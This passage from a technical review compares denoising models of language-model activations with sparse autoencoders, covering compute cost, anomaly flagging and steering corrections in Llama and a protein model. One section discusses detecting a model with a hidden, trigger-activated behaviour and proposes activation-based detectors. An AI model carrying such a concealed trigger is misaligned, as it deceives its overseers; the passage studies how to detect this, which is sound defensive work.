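| Llama1B | SAE encoder | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Llama1B | GLP, 24 blocks | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama8B | Host, up to the middle layer | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama8B | SAE encoder | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama8B | GLP, 6 blocks | 3.4 | 6.8 |

On Llama1B, reading all the meta-neurons takes about 100 times as much compute as reading all the SAE features and nearly seven times as much as producing the activation. On Llama8B, it takes about six times as much as reading the SAE features and roughly the same as producing the activation. Reading a unit in the first block takes far less, because the later blocks don't have to run, while reading one in a late block requires running almost the whole GLP. The baseball unit is in the first block, so monitoring it on every token would take very little compute.

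The difference in training is similar. Training on a billion activations takes about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations for either of these GLPs, compared with $4 \times 10^{17}$ for an SAE of the size used for Llama1B and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ for one of the size used for Llama8B.

An oracle the size of Llama8B that processes a prompt of 50 tokens and generates an answer of 10 needs about $60 \times 16 = 960$ billion operations, or 140 times as many as the GLP. A person can read the oracle's one answer immediately, whereas the GLP produces 98,304 numbers that nobody has labelled yet.

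### Flagging unusual activations

A GLP might also help find unknown concepts without using its units. Luo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that a high denoising loss could flag activations unlike those the host usually produces, as it does for unusual images.

The closest test is by Hinjos and Urcelay, who push the activations of the small protein model toward greater hydrophobicity. The loss rises steadily with the size of the push, from 0.869 for untouched activations to 1.743 for the strongest edit. Correcting the edited activations with the GLP lowers the loss to 0.944. The edits keep each activation's length constant, so the GLP must have learned something about which directions are typical.

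However, these figures are averages, and the strongest edit is very large, at 64% of a typical activation's length before rescaling. The figures therefore don't show that a single natural but unusual activation would stand out from ordinary variation. The drop after correction is also weak evidence that the activation has become realistic, because the same GLP corrects and scores it.

A high loss is also the wrong criterion for some unusual activations. Suppose the $d$ standardised coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The best denoiser's expected loss on an activation $z_0$, averaged over noise levels, is then

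$$L(z_0) = \frac{\pi}{4}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert z_0 \rVert^2}{d}\right).$$

A typical activation has $\lVert z_0 \rVert^2 \approx d$ and a loss of 1.57. An activation with every coordinate at its average has half that loss, 0.79, but it would almost never occur, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all activations lie at a distance of about 64 from the average.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which uses flow matching on recordings of brain activity, describes the same problem for probability density. The densest region can lie outside the region that contains almost all the data. One correction, called typicality, compares a score with its usual value instead of looking only for low density. A detector based on a GLP should likewise flag both unusually low and unusually high losses.

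A different approach has already had some success on models with hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a reference model to match a suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a hidden behaviour triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter without the obsession was 6.2 standard deviations above the average difference, and the group about obsession with some other fictional franchise was 3.0 above it. The first result is very unlikely to be chance, but the second is weaker evidence because, under a normal distribution, about 0.7 of the 518 groups would be expected to be that high by chance.

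Nobody seems to have tried a GLP on such a model. One could train the GLP on the original host and check whether its loss is unusual on prompts near the trigger, without fine-tuning a new reference model for each suspect model. The SAE's reconstruction error should be the baseline, because it also needs no labels and takes less compute on both Llama hosts.

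## Does a denoising model improve edits to activations?

Correcting edited activations with a GLP improves steering in both the Llama and the protein experiments, but it also changes the output in unintended ways. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. It matters for the comparison with SAEs because SAE directions often steer badly. One suspected cause is that they push activations off the activation manifold. The host's later layers never processed such activations in training, so their output may become repetitive or incoherent. If this is the cause, a model that has learned where activations normally lie should be able to repair the edit.

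*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs steer models much less effectively than prompting does. Wu and colleagues steered answers to ordinary instructions in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero and at least 1 otherwise. SAE features averaged 0.165, so at most one answer in six had a non-zero score on all three. DiffMean, which adds the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, averaged 0.239. Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs, though Wu and colleagues say that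 poor labels explain part of the result.

### How the correction works

Luo and colleagues borrow their correction from an image-editing method, SDEdit, which adds noise to a crudely edited picture and has a diffusion model clean it up. For activations, the steps are as follows:

1. Add the steering vector $w$ to the activation: $h' = h + \alpha w$.
2. Standardise $h'$ and mix it half and half with random noise ($t = 0.5$).
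3. Remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation and put the result into the host in place of $h$.

The noise hides small details, including artefacts of the edit, and the GLP fills in details typical of real activations. More noise removes more artefacts but also more of the intended edit.

This trade has an exact solution if activations follow a normal distribution. Along a principal direction in which the standardised activations have variance $\lambda$, the denoising steps rescale the noisy value so that its variance is $\lambda$ again. The share of the edit that remains is

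$$k = \frac{(1-t)\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\lambda + t^2}}.$$

| Noise level $t$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 92% | 59% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 71% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 39% | 13% | 4% |

The correction therefore keeps most of an edit in directions where activations vary a lot and removes most of it where they barely vary. This helps if the artefacts lie in the low-variance directions, but a rare concept can lie there too. A feature that is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.01, so if nothing else varied along its direction, only a tenth of an edit would remain at $t = 0.5$. A GLP can keep more of the edit than this linear calculation gives if it has learned to recognise the feature and the edit is strong enough to stand out from the noise.

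The correction also replaces content that the edit was meant to leave unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, half of the variance in the result comes from the fresh noise. Luo and colleagues suggest that a GLP with access to the clean activation might lose less information. The correction is also slow, because 20 passes through the GLP for Llama8B take about 136 billion operations per token, more than eight times as many as Llama8B uses.

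### Steering Llama

Luo and colleagues first tested the correction on SAE directions. They took 500 random features from the public SAE for Llama8B and used each one to steer the model's replies to five instructions, producing 2,500 outputs. The steering vectors were between 0.2 and 2 times as long as an average activation. A language model scored each output from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the feature's published description.

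Stronger steering usually makes the concept clearer and the text less fluent, so a comparison at one strength would be misleading. Luo and colleagues plot concept score against fluency over all strengths. With the correction, the outputs reach a higher concept score at the same fluency.

SAE steering can fail because the decoder's direction doesn't match what the encoder detects, or because adding the direction moves the activation off the manifold. Luo and colleagues conclude that the second problem contributes, since their correction targets it. But the corrected text can still be poor. In one published example, the feature represents changes in data or statistics, and the prompt asks for advice on visiting Okinawa. The uncorrected reply rambles about a suspension bridge, while the corrected one compares temperatures, which fits the feature better. At the strengths used for this example,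 fluency averages 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. Luo and colleagues don't compare corrected steering with prompting, so it's unclear how much of the gap in *AxBench* the correction would close.

The improvement was similar for three personality traits in Llama8B-Instruct, tested with 20 questions per trait and ten answers to each question. The GLP had been trained only on activations from the original Llama8B, so the correction can carry over to a further-trained version of that model.

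A third test used DiffMean to steer Llama1B towards positive continuations of 100 neutral text openings. GLPs trained with more compute improved both the sentiment and the fluency. The correction can also remove artefacts, as in an example from Llama8B where the opening is about government plans announced the previous year. Without the correction, the government plans to build a "new" number consisting of a 1 and a long string of zeros. With it, the plan is for a 1,000 km railway line.

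The correction helps mainly when the steering vector is at least as long as a typical activation, and Luo and colleagues average the sentiment results over this range only. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation makes the activation 41% longer, and adding one twice as long makes it 124% longer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restoring a normal length, which doesn't require a learned distribution. Luo and colleagues don't report a control that only rescales the edited activation.

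Small edits may need less help from a denoising model because the host model can partly correct them itself. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) finds that activations lie in separate basins, which are regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby activations. These basins also distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. A denoised activation could therefore look statistically typical and still behave differently from a natural one in the host model.

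Most of the Llama results depend on language models as judges. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found several texts that received a concept score of zero from the *AxBench* judge even though they were on or close to the intended topic. In a small trial, the researchers also found that students rated some qualities more generously than a language model did, but they saw no clear bias toward particular steering methods.

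Luo and colleagues checked their sentiment results without a judge. They steered Llama8B toward positive and negative sentiment on 1,000 openings and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They measured fluency by how probable the text was under Llama8B itself. The correction again gave a better trade-off between sentiment and fluency. This measure of fluency is imperfect because repetitive text can be highly probable, but that would tend to raise the scores of the uncorrected outputs, which are more repetitive in the published examples.

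### Steering proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay steered the smaller ESM-2 model toward higher or lower hydrophobicity, charge and instability (a score computed from the sequence). For each property, their steering direction was the difference in average activation between the top and bottom quarters of proteins. They rescaled every edited activation to its original length, so the concern about length in the Llama tests doesn't apply. Their correction used more noise ($t = 0.7$).

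ESM-2 fills in hidden amino acids, so the experiment rewrites each protein over 30 rounds. In each round, the program hides a random 10% of the positions, edits the activations there, either corrects them or doesn't, and samples new amino acids from ESM-2's predictions. For each property, Hinjos and Urcelay steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down. They report the effect of steering up minus the effect of steering down, so that any side effect that moves all proteins the same way cancels out.

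Each cell in the table shows this contrast without and then with the correction, in standard deviations of the property among natural proteins. At a strength of 1, the steering vector would be as long as an average activation.

| Property | Strength 0.128 | Strength 0.257 | Strength 0.642 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.25 → 2.12 | 0.17 → 3.46 | 3.07 → 7.41 |
| Charge | −0.02 → 1.54 | 0.92 → 3.60 | 7.17 → 9.34 |
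| Instability | 0.23 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 1.59 | 1.08 → 4.13 |

At strength 0.257, the hydrophobicity contrast is +0.08 without the correction and +1.58 with it, in the scale's units. The correction therefore makes much smaller edits effective. At the highest strength, steering also works without the correction, and for charge the correction makes a fairly small difference.

The correction also makes isolated edits more typical under the GLP, removing 91% of the increase in denoising loss that the strongest steering causes.

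It's surprising that the correction makes steering so much more effective, because in the linear calculation, noise of $t = 0.7$ leaves only 39% of an edit along a direction with a variance of 1. One possible reason is that the edits apply to hidden positions, while the GLP's training activations seem to come from complete proteins. The correction may therefore turn the activation of an unknown amino acid into that of a particular one, which the later layers then read out. If so, the improvement depends partly on how ESM-2 generates proteins and is weaker evidence about steering in language models. Training a GLP on activations from hidden positions and repeating the experiment would test this.

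### The correction has a direction of its own

Hinjos and Urcelay ran the same procedure without steering to isolate the effect of the correction. Without the correction, rewriting raised the hydrophobicity of hydrophilic proteins by 0.35 and lowered that of hydrophobic ones by 0.28, so both groups moved toward ordinary values. With the correction, hydrophobicity rose by 1.15 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. The correction therefore adds about 0.8 in both groups, or 1.77 standard deviations.

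The reason is that typical activations correspond to typical amino acids. The corrected proteins gained leucine and valine, both hydrophobic, and lost several charged amino acids. Net charge barely changed, because the losses of positive and negative amino acids nearly cancelled. Instability fell by 0.70 standard deviations.

The up-minus-down contrast removes this shift, so the shift can't explain the results in the table. But it would affect anyone who uses the method, since making a protein less hydrophobic means working against the correction. A GLP trained on web pages could likewise pull a language model toward typical web text. The main Llama steering tests don't check for this, because they include no run with the correction but without steering.

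### Finished proteins are no more natural

The correction's effect on typicality doesn't last. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the activations from corrected runs were no more typical than those from uncorrected ones. ESM-2 uses each corrected activation to select an amino acid, then computes new activations from the sequence alone the next time it processes the protein.

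The proteins also become less likely to fold well. ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structure, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 called pTM. The six groups of starting proteins had average scores between 0.37 and 0.65, which fell to between 0.23 and 0.32 after the rewriting loop without steering or correction. Adding steering or the correction hardly changed this, so the rewriting itself causes the damage. Thirty rounds that each rewrite 10% of the positions replace about 96% of them at least once ($1 - 0.9^{30}$), but the scores stay close to those of the starting proteins only when up to about 15% are replaced.

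Hinjos and Urcelay also tried a search that makes a fixed number of substitutions and favours those to which the host assigns high probability. With 50 substitutions, the average pTM was 0.41, but the hydrophobicity contrast was only 0.51 even at the highest strength. Fewer changes thus give more natural proteins but weaker steering, and both ways of choosing amino acids have this trade-off.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

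Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to produce four structural motifs by fixing the value of an SAE feature. For each motif, they chose the feature that detected it best by F1. They started from random chains of 25 to 40 amino acids and generated 100 proteins for each setting.

Only the helix improved consistently, and the correction alone produced most of that improvement. The average share of amino acids in helices was 54% with neither the SAE feature nor the correction, 73% with the feature at its lowest setting, and 77% with the correction alone. Using both gave at most 80%. The correction seems to favour helices by itself, much as it favours hydrophobic proteins.

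The correction lowered the share of beta strands at most settings. The apparent increase in coiled coils, in which helices wind around each other, came from the detection program counting long single helices. The zinc-finger feature was the strongest detector of the four but never produced a complete zinc finger, partly because the edit can't coordinate distant amino acids. The corrected sequences resembled zinc fingers somewhat more, mainly because they contained more histidine.

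*AxBench* shows the same gap between detection and control in language models, where amino acid position is not a factor. The table gives averages over both Gemma models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
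| SAE feature chosen by its AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features by their AUC made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than either kind of SAE feature.

For example, suppose an activation is $(s + n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the concept and $n$ is something unrelated. The first coordinate minus the second equals $s$, so $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1. The direction that changes only the concept is $(1, 0)$, which is a worse detector because it also responds to $n$. An SAE can avoid this problem because it uses an encoder vector to detect the concept and a separate decoder vector to steer, although training doesn't guarantee that the decoder vector changes only the concept.

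Detection can still help in choosing features to steer with. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features for Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench*, but worse than prompting. Their method also measures each feature's effect on the output, but leaving this measure out made little difference. These were favourable cases, because they kept only the 50 best matches, and prompting also did better with these simpler labels. Their matching score penalises false alarms heavily, which may make it better than AUC for choosing features to steer with.

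The steering experiments don't show whether meta-neurons can control a model's behavior, because the steering directions come from SAEs or averages of activations and the GLP only corrects the edited activations.

### Other ways to stay on the manifold

Several other methods from 2026 try to keep edits realistic instead of repairing them afterward. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations that encode the mean of a distribution, for means from 300 to 700. Moving along a straight line between two groups of activations gave predictions that didn't match any of the intended distributions. Moving along a curve fitted through the activations kept the predictions much closer to the target. This supports the idea that leaving the manifold causes damage. However, fitting such a curve requires examples ordered by the property being edited.

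*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model loses more capability as steering moves its activations farther from the manifold. The good performance of steering methods that stay closer to the manifold is more direct evidence for this. The study of basins adjusts the steering strength so that an activation moves from one basin to another. This made a model more likely to produce words in a chosen language than steering with a fixed strength did.

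Flow models can also take the goal of the edit as input. UniSteer, by Shi and colleagues, moves an activation partway toward noise and back, guided by a written description of the desired behaviour. It can combine several descriptions in one model. A GLP takes no description and can only return the activation to what is typical, so it may erase part of an edit. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also uses a flow in place of a fixed steering vector. No published work seems to compare these methods with GLP correction on the same host and concepts.
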